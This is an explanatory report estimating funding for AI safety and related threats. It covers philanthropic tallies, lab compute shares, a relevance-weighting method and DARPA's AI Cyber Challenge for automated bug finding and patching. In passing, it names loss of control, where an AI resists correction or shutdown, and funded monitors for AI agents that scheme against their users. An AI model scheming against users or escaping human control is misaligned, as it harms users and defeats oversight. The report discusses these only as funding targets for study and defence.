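# Spending on AI threats that is not counted as AI safety

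## What existing estimates of AI safety spending include

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. Foundations, AI companies, universities and governments all fund this work, and people in the field have tried for about a decade to estimate the total. Donors use these estimates to judge neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives. If the best opportunities are funded first, an extra dollar does more good on a problem that few others fund.

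Existing estimates mostly count money labelled "AI safety", but much other spending is relevant to the same dangers. Governments spend billions of dollars a year on cyber defence and pandemic preparedness. Competition authorities sue technology companies, and online platforms pay staff to remove scams and fake accounts. Estimates of the funding for a single threat can therefore range from almost nothing to billions of dollars, depending on whether they include this other spending.

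Labelled spending is money that its funder, its recipient or a published tally classes as AI safety. Outside spending is money that may reduce an AI threat but that nobody classes that way. A dollar of general cyber defence probably does less against AI-enabled attacks than a dollar aimed at them, so adding the two totals without adjustment would be misleading. Effective spending is labelled spending plus a discounted amount of outside spending.

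Whether spending addresses a threat depends on the threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm and how. Five threat models cover most of the money. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, criminals or state hackers use models to find and exploit software flaws. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the most capable models can already find critical vulnerabilities at large scale, which helps defenders but increases the risk to hospitals and the energy grid. In an AI-enabled biological attack, a model gives someone the knowledge or planning they lacked to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reports predictions that models able to help develop catastrophic bioweapons will arrive within a few years.

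Loss of control over AI systems occurs when a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, without any attacker involved, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Concentration of power occurs when a company, a government or a small group inside either one uses AI to gain power that courts, voters and rivals cannot check. AI-enabled fraud and manipulation is the use of generated text, voices and video to cheat people out of money or influence their beliefs.

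### Adding up grant lists

Traditional estimates of AI safety spending add up grants listed in public databases. One funding overview, last revised in January 2025, totals the AI safety grants on the main foundations' public lists by year, leaving out the largest foundation's gifts to a smaller fund that is also included. Its 2023 totals were about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, then probably the largest AI safety funder in the world, and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

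The overview covers only research on risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks. It leaves out disinformation, privacy, fairness and effects on jobs because its author thought those problems were less neglected and less important in the long run. That choice excludes spending on fraud and manipulation, so a project against political deepfakes is not counted, however large its budget. A reader who took the total to cover all AI threats would wrongly conclude that nobody works on these problems.

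Estimates of academic spending on AI safety depend heavily on whose work is counted. The overview's model gives $220,000 a year if it counts only academics within the effective altruism movement (the donor community from which much AI safety money comes), and $64 million if it also includes relevant work by everyone else. The overview's final estimate is about $1 million in a normal year and $11 million for 2023, when the US National Science Foundation started a programme in the area.

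Grant lists don't include company payrolls, so the overview estimates spending on company safety teams separately. It estimates how many people at each company work on safety, multiplies by a typical salary, and doubles the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two research nonprofits, whose total spending was 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. Assuming five to twenty safety staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, ten to forty at Anthropic, and five to fifteen at the start-up Conjecture, the overview estimates about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That estimate is now out of date. Its author suspected it was too low because a large AI company spends far more on computing than a nonprofit does, and that suspicion now looks right.

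### The count for 2026

Philanthropic funding has since grown several times over. The most complete current list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the funding platform Manifund's guide for grant seekers, last revised on 1 November 2026. It covers thirteen funders, whose listed amounts total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the 2026 figure rests on |
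|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | The funder's own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A hiring page, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main round |
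| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Grants to 1 November, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | A €50M pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donations to 1 November, extrapolated |
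| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left over from its predecessor |

Manifund acknowledges that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that then makes grants of its own. Other overlaps include the $2.77 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026 and the roughly $2 million that the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor put into Lightcone Commons. The double counting looks minor, since these overlaps would add up to about one percent of the 2026 total even if all of BlueDot's grant money came from Coefficient.

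More important, about $650 million of the 2026 column, or 35 percent, is guesswork, because the rows for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis are not based on lists of grants. An estimate from the summer of 2026 put that year's giving by Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, at about $350 million, by doubling the six-month growth in a running total on its website. The current figure of $200 million comes from a target in Longview's recruitment material. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare.

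Coefficient Giving supplies 72 percent of the 2025 column. Manifund calculated the foundation's $409 million by adding two of its funds: $324 million from one for advanced AI and $85 million from one for opportunities in global catastrophic risk generally. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, gives $351 million for the same year, for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The two figures differ by $58 million, nearly as much as Longview gave in 2025.

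That post also lists biosecurity separately: $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Some of this money presumably guards against pathogens designed with the help of AI, yet Coefficient's AI safety figure excludes it. BlueDot's grants go to both AI safety and biosecurity, but Manifund counts the whole sum as AI safety, so whether biosecurity spending is included can depend on the funder.

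Coefficient Giving reports commitments, many of which run for years, so what grantees spend in 2026 will be well below what funders promise them in 2026. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Tallies that rely on public databases can also miss grants, which partly offsets this overstatement. Manifund found that Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was missing from the foundation's own list.

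A narrower definition reduces the total further. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) models future donations from a 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion for what he calls strict AI safety. That is 39 percent of the bulletin's sum, and less than Coefficient says it committed by itself that year. The bulletin's and Chuzeville's totals can both be right because they use different definitions. Labelled spending, as defined above, follows the wider definition because it accepts the classification used by the funder or tally.

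### The split by threat

None of these tallies divides its total among the five threats. The closest is a breakdown by cause of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The person who made it read the websites of 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes. The minimum for each cause counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The maximum adds the full grant of every organisation that does some work on it, and the best guess is the average of the two.

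| Cause | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4M | $28.2M–$30.6M |
| Biosecurity | $2.6M | $2.3M–$2.9M |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2M | $0.03M–$0.3M |
| Various | $2.1M | $1.3M–$2.9M |

The ranges are narrow enough that the order of magnitude can be trusted. AI received about 86 percent of $34.2 million, and biosecurity received between 7 and 8 percent. But "AI" is a single category, which would include both an organisation that tests models for hacking ability and one that campaigns against monopoly power. The biosecurity category does not separate AI-assisted attacks from natural outbreaks. The fund is also small, at about 6 percent of the bulletin's 2025 total, and its donor favours particular causes, including liability laws and off-switches for AI.

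For 2026, the same fund split its main round into tracks. Manifund reports $31.2 million for a Freedom Track, $13.5 million for a Main Track, $8.0 million for a Fairness Track and another $10.4 million outside the tracks. The track names may reflect concerns about power, but the tracks are a way to organise recommendations, and nobody has published a breakdown of the fund's grants by threat.

Manifund launched Trace, a grant-level database, in August 2026. By November it listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,900 grants, some dating back to 2007. A reader could in principle sort these by threat, but the tags mark cause areas, and Manifund warns that an AI system assigned most of them and may have made errors. For funders that do not report their donations, Trace includes a guessed lump sum. Individual grants account for 9 percent of the $47 million listed for the Tactical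 Opportunities Fund.

Funders often consider several threats at once. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German technology investor set up in 2026, lists loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and power concentration among its interests, but gives no amounts for any of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, runs a fund of just over $10 million called the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, a detector for disguised biological threats and automated tests of biosecurity risks. These grants are all labelled AI safety, and they address at least two different threats.

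The best available guess is that loss of control receives the largest share. Coefficient's grants of $160 million to Resolution and $70 million to Redwood pay for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions or under human control, and the bulletin lists no grant of similar size for concentration of power or for fraud. Because this guess is based on a few very large grants from one foundation, it is enough to rank the threats roughly but not to give a dollar figure for each.

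### Inside the laboratories

No leading AI company has published its internal safety spending in dollars, let alone divided it by threat. The few percentages available are pledges, proposals or modelling assumptions rather than measurements. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, a group of researchers including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites both figures in modelling how a laboratory might divide its computing power, and its baseline assumes that 5 percent goes to safety.

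Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories disclose how they allocate compute, or computing power, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute, including what serves customers, so Anthropic's figure would probably be lower than Gan's if both were measured the same way.

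A rough conversion into dollars is still possible. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If half of this went to research and development, 6 percent of that half would be $1.2 billion a year. Gan reads one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, a category somewhat wider than research. Using 73 percent instead of half would give about $1.75 billion, close to the bulletin's total for 2026.

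The research share is an assumption, and one week in July may not be typical, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were considerably off. At the current rate, Anthropic's spending on safety compute would fall below the $566 million that all the listed philanthropists gave in 2025 only if research made up less than about 24 percent of its compute bill. The old headcount method gave an estimate of $6 million to $32 million a year for Anthropic.

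Others have tried to infer the safety share from what companies publish, as the January 2026 analysis *how much of ai labs research is safety* does, though its author doubts that a company's papers reveal much about its priorities. Compute is a better guide to cost, but calculating the safety share of compute depends on the company's own decision about which projects to call safety. Gan points out that outsiders can more easily see how much compute a laboratory uses than tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can also make models more capable.

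## How to count work that was not meant as AI safety

Outside the laboratories, too, safety work is hard to separate from other work. A hospital that backs up its records and patches its servers becomes a harder target for every attacker, including one who uses AI, but its accounts have no separate line for protection against AI attacks. Most causes get this kind of help from people working on other problems.

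### Direct and indirect effort

The usual starting point comes from a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

- Scale: how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem.
- Solvability: what fraction of the problem a doubling of resources would solve.
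- Neglectedness: how few people or dollars the problem already has.

Written as ratios, the three multiply to give the quantity a donor wants:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, $100 million a year is spent on it, and doubling that spending would solve a tenth of the problem. The second $100 million would then do 100 units of good, or one unit per million dollars. If the problem already received $1 billion a year, doubling the spending would cost ten times as much for the same result. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of spending solves a similar share of the problem.

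It scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. A problem that receives $100 million a year gets 6 points for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 billion gets 2. Counting a large government budget as part of a small field can lower its neglectedness score by four points, which divides the estimated value of the next dollar by 100.

It matters a great deal which spending we count. Direct effort is work meant to solve a problem, and indirect effort is work that helps solve it but has another purpose. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Few researchers try to prevent its causes, but biomedical research as a whole is enormous, and most of the progress against ageing probably comes from that indirect effort.

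An earlier version of the framework tried to count such accidental contributions, but this proved impractical. The current version counts only direct effort under neglectedness and corrects for the rest under solvability. If others have already tried many of the promising approaches while pursuing their own aims, doubling the small direct effort will solve less of the problem, so solvability should get a lower score.

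The rule is sound, but it makes the whole correction in the factor that 80,000 Hours itself calls typically the hardest to score. People often quote the neglectedness figure alone for AI safety, which omits the correction.

### Effective spending

80,000 Hours also accepts an alternative, which is to weight all effort by how directly it bears on the problem and count the weighted total. Effective spending does this in dollars:

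E = D + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …

D is labelled spending on a threat, and each B is an outside budget. Each w is that budget's relevance weight, which is the value of one outside dollar against the threat as a fraction of the value of one labelled dollar. A weight of 0.1 means that ten dollars from the outside budget do as much as one labelled dollar.

With logarithmic returns, progress rises with the logarithm of E, and the value of the next labelled dollar is proportional to

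(importance × tractability) ÷ E

Importance is another word for scale, and tractability here is the share of the problem that a doubling of E would solve.

A threat might have $10 million of labelled spending and a $900 million outside budget with a weight of 0.1. The outside budget then contributes $90 million, so E is $100 million. If a donor adds $10 million, labelled spending doubles and its base-2 logarithm rises by 1. But E rises only from $100 million to $110 million, so log₂(E) rises by only 0.14. Ignoring the $90 million therefore overstates the gain about sevenfold. The overstatement would be close to tenfold, the ratio of E to labelled spending, for a very small gift, and about three and a half times for a gift of $100 million.

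The weight is often unknown, but it helps to calculate the break-even weight, at which outside spending counts for as much as labelled spending. For a single budget, this is D ÷ B, here 10 ÷ 900, or about 1.1 percent. Even if 99 percent of the outside budget is irrelevant, counting the rest nearly doubles the estimate of what the threat receives.

Lowering solvability and counting effective spending are two ways to make the same correction. The table shows the results of both for the example, along with the two ways of mixing them up, where one doubling of E has a value of 1.

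| Spending counted | Solvability | Value of a doubling | Cost of that doubling | Value per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled only | Lowered | 0.14 | $10M | 0.014 |
| Effective | Not lowered | 1 | $100M | 0.010 |
| Effective | Lowered | 0.14 | $100M | 0.0014 |
| Labelled only | Not lowered | 1 | $10M | 0.10 |

The first two rows show the consistent methods. Their results differ by less than a third of a point on the 80,000 Hours scale, because doubling E takes a much larger gift than doubling D and returns diminish as the gift grows. For very small gifts, the two methods would agree exactly.

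The third row applies the discount twice, so its answer is seven to ten times too low. An analyst can easily make this mistake without noticing, by adding outside budgets to the spending total and then using a solvability score that someone else has already lowered for the same reason. The fourth row makes no correction, and its answer is about seventy times the third row's, although both describe the same threat and the same money.

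### University research as a worked case

Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) applied this kind of weighting to universities. Leech, then a PhD student, was responding to claims that fewer than 100 people worked on making AI safe, or that the field had less than $50 million a year. He thought these figures left out relevant research by academics with no connection to effective altruism. Of the five threats, his estimate concerns loss of control, because his subject was the control of very advanced AI.

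He counted people instead of dollars and began with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists that he estimated were working on AI. He then estimated the relevant share of their work:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of that research that also makes present systems safer. Robustness work is an example, since a system that fails on noisy input is both weak and unsafe. S is the share of research aimed directly at short-term safety, and SL is the part of that work that carries over to the long-term problem. Leech assumed that a unit of this adjacent work was 80 percent less effective than a unit of work aimed at the long-term problem, giving it a relevance weight of 0.2.

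In an invented example where 90 percent of research is on capabilities, 5 percent is on short-term safety and both overlaps are 10 percent, the filter gives a relevant share of 1.4 percent. That is about 1,300 people, equivalent to about 260 dedicated researchers after the discount. SL appears in both terms, so halving it halves the answer, and the answer would be zero if nothing learned from short-term work applied to advanced systems.

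Leech had several rough counts of the dedicated AI safety field, including about 110 researchers in a review of work published in 2019. Academia would match those 110 people if about 0.6 percent of its AI research were relevant. Because that threshold is so low, Leech could be confident that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated one, even though his interval was very wide and he had little confidence in any particular number. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

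Leech also left out industry research, other academic fields, and professors' influence on students and policy, all of which would have raised the estimate. The dedicated field has since grown to about 600 people in technical work and 500 in other roles, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). With 600 technical staff and Leech's old figure for academia, the threshold would be about 3 percent. McAleese concedes that his method, which counts the staff of AI safety organisations, misses people elsewhere who contribute part of their time.

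Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded Redwood Research, discounted work not aimed at alignment much more heavily. He replied to Leech that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will not help much with its core problems. Leech had listed nine relevant academic ideas from about two decades, and two from the dedicated field in a single year that Leech considered more significant. To Shlegeris, this seemed inconsistent with Leech's claim about the relative productivity of academia and the dedicated field. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value.

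The disagreement has only a small effect on estimates of neglectedness. If the dedicated field does 70 percent of the valuable work, effective effort is 1.4 times the dedicated effort. If academia contributes as much as the dedicated field, effective effort is twice the dedicated effort. On the 80,000 Hours scale, these corrections are 0.3 and 0.6 points. The disagreement does matter to a funder deciding whether to pay for a university chair or a specialist institute.

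Other replies show how little anyone knew about the weight itself. Vojta Kovařík, a researcher whom Leech thanks for comments, asked how much usefulness work loses when its author has never heard of the larger danger. He would not have been surprised by a loss of 10 percent or of 98 percent. The 1,300 people in the invented example would then be equivalent to almost 1,200 dedicated researchers or to 26.

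A reader who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics pointed out that companies have strong commercial reasons to make models robust, so Leech had, if anything, missed a large contribution. The same reader judged that over 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how models work inside. Sorting budgets by topic or keyword is therefore inadequate, because two subjects that both sound like safety can deserve very different weights.

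Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, accepted Leech's central point but questioned what follows from it. He noted that nearly every cause benefits from work in neighbouring fields, so AI safety should fall in the ranking only if it benefits more than the others do. In the formula, the effect on the ranking depends on the ratio of E to D. If E is ten times D for every threat, including the outside money lowers every estimate by the same factor and the ranking does not change.

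Todd expected the effect to be larger for causes that look very small. He thought it probably made AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, though perhaps not relative to research on how to set global priorities. Leech agreed about the ranking but said the absolute level still matters to people planning their work, who need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

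### How governments tag money with several purposes

Aid agencies have been assigning relevance weights for years, on a much larger scale. Rich countries have promised to help poorer ones with climate change, and many projects they fund, such as irrigation schemes or railways, serve both climate and other goals. Since 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has had a system for marking such projects, called the Rio markers after the UN conventions on climate, biodiversity and desertification.

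An official gives each project one of three scores. According to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, climate is a principal objective if the project would not have taken place without that objective. It is a significant objective if it is important to the project's design but not the main reason for it. Otherwise, the official scores the project as not targeting climate.

The score covers the whole project, including parts that have little to do with climate, and the OECD calls the markers descriptive rather than strictly quantitative. Even so, twenty of the thirty donors covered in the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied to Climate Change Rio marker data* (2024) multiply project budgets by fixed percentages to calculate the climate finance they report to the UN. Nearly all of them use 100 percent for principal objectives. For significant objectives, most use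 between 30 and 50 percent, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia use 100. A $10 million project with climate as a significant objective would add $3 million to Canada's climate finance, $4 million to Norway's, $5 million to Japan's and $10 million to Poland's.

Donors that assess projects one by one tend to arrive at lower shares than donors that apply a flat one. France's development agency assesses projects this way, and its most common share for significant objectives is 22 or 23 percent, while other French agencies apply a flat 40 percent. Finland's most common shares are 20 percent for adapting to climate change and 10 percent for limiting it. The Netherlands normally uses 40 percent, but used between 1 and 27 percent for a few large programmes it examined separately. The Dutch may have picked those programmes because 40 percent looked too high for them. Even so, the OECD figures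 suggest that a flat weight for "partly relevant" money is likely to be about twice the share that a project-by-project assessment would give.

The European Union adapted the markers for its own budget, counting 0, 40 or 100 percent of each item's spending as climate spending. Using this method, the European Commission reported that it had spent €216 billion on climate action between 2014 and 2020, or 20.1 percent of the budget, just above its target of 20 percent. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimated that this total was overstated by at least €72 billion and that the true share was around 13 percent. Farm spending accounted for over 80 percent of the overstatement.

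Even a small weight on a large cyber or health budget can greatly overstate spending on AI threats, as happened with climate spending in the EU's farm budget. Farmers who receive EU payments must follow certain rules on soil and land, and the Commission counted a fifth of the relevant payments as making a moderate contribution to climate action. Moderate contributions count at 40 percent, so the overall weight was 8 percent. The budget was so large that this still produced €17.5 billion of climate spending. The European Court of Auditors judged the real contribution negligible. The fifth represented the penalty for breaking the rules, but actual penalties were much lower and often just a warning. Similarly, a 5 percent weight on a $20 billion cyber budget would add $1 billion of effective spending, nearly twice what the philanthropists on Manifund's list gave in 2025, even if the budget did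 nothing about AI.

The auditors also asked what the money had changed. Another group of farm payments, counted as €28 billion of climate spending, did come with climate-related conditions. But most farmers already met them, and studies found changed practices on only 2 to 5 percent of farmland. Outside spending on AI threats needs the same test, because calling a security team's work defence against AI adds no protection if the team would have patched the same servers anyway.

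Some weights may be negative. The Commission tracked only the possible benefits of its spending. Yet modelling studies cited by the European Court of Auditors suggest that EU farm emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2 percent lower without direct payments, though emissions abroad would rise somewhat as a result. One of Leech's readers similarly objected that most academic AI research seemed to advance capabilities at least as much as safety. If faster progress makes loss of control more likely, part of that research should have a negative weight.

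Finer categories did not solve the problem. The EU's pandemic recovery fund sorted its spending into 181 types of activity, each with a coefficient for how much of it counted as climate spending, and counted €275 billion of €648 billion in total. The European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024) found that this method relied heavily on approximation and that reporting was disconnected from actual costs and results. Kate Abnett of Reuters reported that, according to the auditors, the climate total could be at least €34.5 billion too high. Their examples of spending with only a tenuous link to climate included IT systems for a water supply.

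These errors mostly overstated spending, probably because governments had promised to spend set amounts. The share of bilateral aid with a climate marker has risen from 7 to 27 percent since 2009, according to Development Initiatives, and the Center for Global Development (2020) argued that much of the recent increase in aid marked as limiting climate change came from relabelling. The incentive to relabel remains in the next EU budget, which is due to have a single tracking system and a 35 percent target for climate and environmental spending. The campaign group ClientEarth warns that large sums could get the label without justification. No government has yet promised to spend a given share of its budget on AI threats. If one does, its security and health agencies will have the same reason to count their existing work as spending on AI threats.

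### Boundaries, complements and the limits of neglectedness

How neglected a problem looks can depend on how it is defined. A great deal of money is spent fighting fraud, for example, but very little of it targets fraud with cloned voices. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank as more pressing than a broad one, and that someone motivated could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Assessing scale and spending for the same problem partly corrects for this. An analyst who counts only the money spent on cloned-voice fraud should also count only the losses from that fraud.

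Weighting spending by its relevance to AI safety makes the choice of boundary matter less, because money just outside the boundary still counts in part. Chuzeville's strict total for 2025 was 39 percent of Manifund's wider one. If the wider total contains the strict one and the difference is given a weight of one half, the weighted total is about 69 percent of the wider one. The method is still somewhat arbitrary, because spending labelled as AI safety counts in full regardless of what it funds.

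The formula also assumes that outside work can replace labelled work. A commenter on Leech's post pointed out that this is true for some parts of AI safety but not others. Two methods of supervising a model may be substitutes, so underfunding one does little harm. But a system probably has to be both aligned and robust, so extra spending on robustness cannot make up for missing work on alignment.

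The mathematics changes in that case. In a discussion of how money and talent combine, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff suggested multiplying the square roots of the two instead of adding them. If labelled spending (D) and outside spending (B) combine in the same way, effective spending is √D × √B. With logarithmic returns, progress then depends on half the logarithm of D plus half the logarithm of B, so the value of another labelled dollar does not depend on B, and the donor who ignored the $900 million budget would have made no mistake. Adding is the better model where both kinds of money pay for the same thing, such as finding flaws in the same software, but a poor one where outside agencies could act only after someone else had solved a technical problem.

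That suggestion was a reply to *Against neglectedness*, which criticizes the framework more generally. One of its objections is that the percentages in the three ratios cancel, so any other quantity would serve equally well as a middle term. This is true, so the split is useful only where people can estimate the three factors more easily than the value of a dollar directly.

The essay's objections to diminishing returns are stronger. Work on some problems, such as developing a vaccine, achieves almost nothing until it is complete, and *Against neglectedness* suggests that making advanced AI safe may be one of these problems. Earlier spending on such a problem does not use up the best opportunities, because somebody has to do all of the work. Returns should also fall more slowly on large problems, which involve more separate tasks. Building a robust system of global governance, for example,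 involves far more of them than eliminating a single parasitic disease. Cyber defence is probably large in this sense because a vast number of systems each need repair, so billions of dollars in spending may leave plenty of good work undone.

The best opportunities in a well-funded field can also go unfunded for years. *Against neglectedness* reviewed a list of 76 British animal charities and found four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which its author expected most effective altruists to regard as by far the most important near-term issue in the area. A newcomer with better priorities could do a lot of good in that crowded field. This is a reason to give large budgets for AI threats low relevance weights, and to find out what a budget buys before treating its size as evidence that the work is being done.

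The reason a problem is short of money also affects how well neglectedness predicts the value of a dollar. If other funders shared a donor's values and knew as much, they would move money towards the best opportunities until the last dollar did equal good everywhere. A small budget would then not indicate a good opportunity, and a cause with no money at all would probably be a bad one. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it, and suggests asking whether markets, governments or other donors are likely to solve the problem. Banks lose money to fraud and governments fear for their power grids, so both have reasons of their own to pay for defence. An AI company would bear only a small part of the harm if people lost control of its system, so underfunding of work on that risk is easier to explain as a failure of incentives.

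80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their total scores differ by at least four points, which is a hundredfold difference in value per dollar. It treats a difference of three points (about thirtyfold) or less as closer to a tie. By that standard, the sevenfold error in the example, worth 1.7 points, would not decide a ranking by itself. If outside spending were still a hundred times labelled spending after weighting, the threat's score would drop by four points.

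## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the US government ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that paid teams of researchers to build programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. It was not labelled as AI safety, and its funders are not on Manifund's list. But software with fewer flaws is harder to attack, with or without AI. The organisers also published enough about the results for others to check what the money bought.

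DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the competition. ARPA-H, its counterpart for health, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. In March 2025, DARPA (2025) expected total prizes to exceed $29 million, including $8.5 million for the top three teams in the final. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, gives the total as $30.5 million, probably because it counts $1.4 million that the agencies added later. Neither total includes the cost of running the competition. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, and Microsoft donated cloud-computing credits.

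Forty-two teams took part in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later. The teams worked on open-source C and Java software that runs in hospitals, power plants and water utilities.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

DARPA called each entry a cyber reasoning system. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code of all seven finalists' systems and the competition's records. The final lasted about 143 hours, during which nobody could intervene in the systems' operation. The systems had to respond to three kinds of event. When a project issued a new release, the system searched all of its code. When developers merged a change, it searched the change and the code around it. When another tool raised a security alert, it had to determine whether the alert was genuine.

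A system usually searches for flaws in two ways at once. One is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. Language models improve the fuzzer's starting inputs by reading the code and writing short Python scripts that generate promising ones. In the other, models read the code, list the places that look faulty, discard the unlikely ones and try to write an input that triggers each remaining flaw. Some teams split this last step between one agent that works out how to reach the faulty line and another that makes it fail.

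The fuzzer receives the model's near misses and may alter one into a working input. Its records also show the model which parts of the code no input has reached yet. An input that reliably causes a crash or other abnormal behaviour is a proof of vulnerability.

To see what the models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that it missed. Many of these are triggered only by inputs that a fuzzer's random changes almost never produce, such as a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form.

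The system then uses a model to trace the cause of the crash from the crash report and draft a patch. It rebuilds the software with the patch, runs the crashing input again and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error and tries again. Some systems also fuzz the patched program for a few minutes or use a second model to judge the repair. Most systems drop duplicate patches before submitting. The system can also link the proof, the patch and any related alert in a single report, which gains points if the links are right and loses points if they are wrong.

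The scoring favoured repairs over discoveries. A patch was worth up to 6 points, a proof up to 2 and a correct judgement of an alert up to 1, and all three lost value with time:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × time allowed))

A patch submitted halfway through the allotted time therefore earned 4.5 points. The organisers also multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions. This barely lowers the score of a system that is right 90 percent of the time, but cuts the score of one that is right 40 percent of the time by 13 percent. Theori, a US and South Korean security company, lost 16.3 points to this penalty. Without it, Theori would have finished second instead of third and won another $1.5 million.

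### Results of the final

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Some sources say that teams found 77 percent of the planted flaws in the final, rather than 86. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, and Carney, the programme's manager, used that number in the slides he showed in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which gives 77 percent found and 61 percent patched. DARPA later reduced the count to 63 after a review, while the 54 discoveries stayed the same. An episode of DARPA's own podcast still uses 70. The corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), wrongly describes the 68 percent patched as a share of the flaws that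 teams identified. It is a share of all 63, and the teams patched 80 percent of those they identified.

Counts of the real, unplanted flaws also vary. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, with patches for 12.

The seven teams spent $359,000 on the final round, including $82,000 on queries to language models. Carney's slides give an average cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement of an alert or a linked report, so $152 is not the price of a repair. At that average, $359,000 would cover nearly 2,400 successes, so the count must include many successes on the same flaw. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones that the teams patched gives about $6,600 per flaw. This overestimates what one system would cost, because seven teams were working on the same code.

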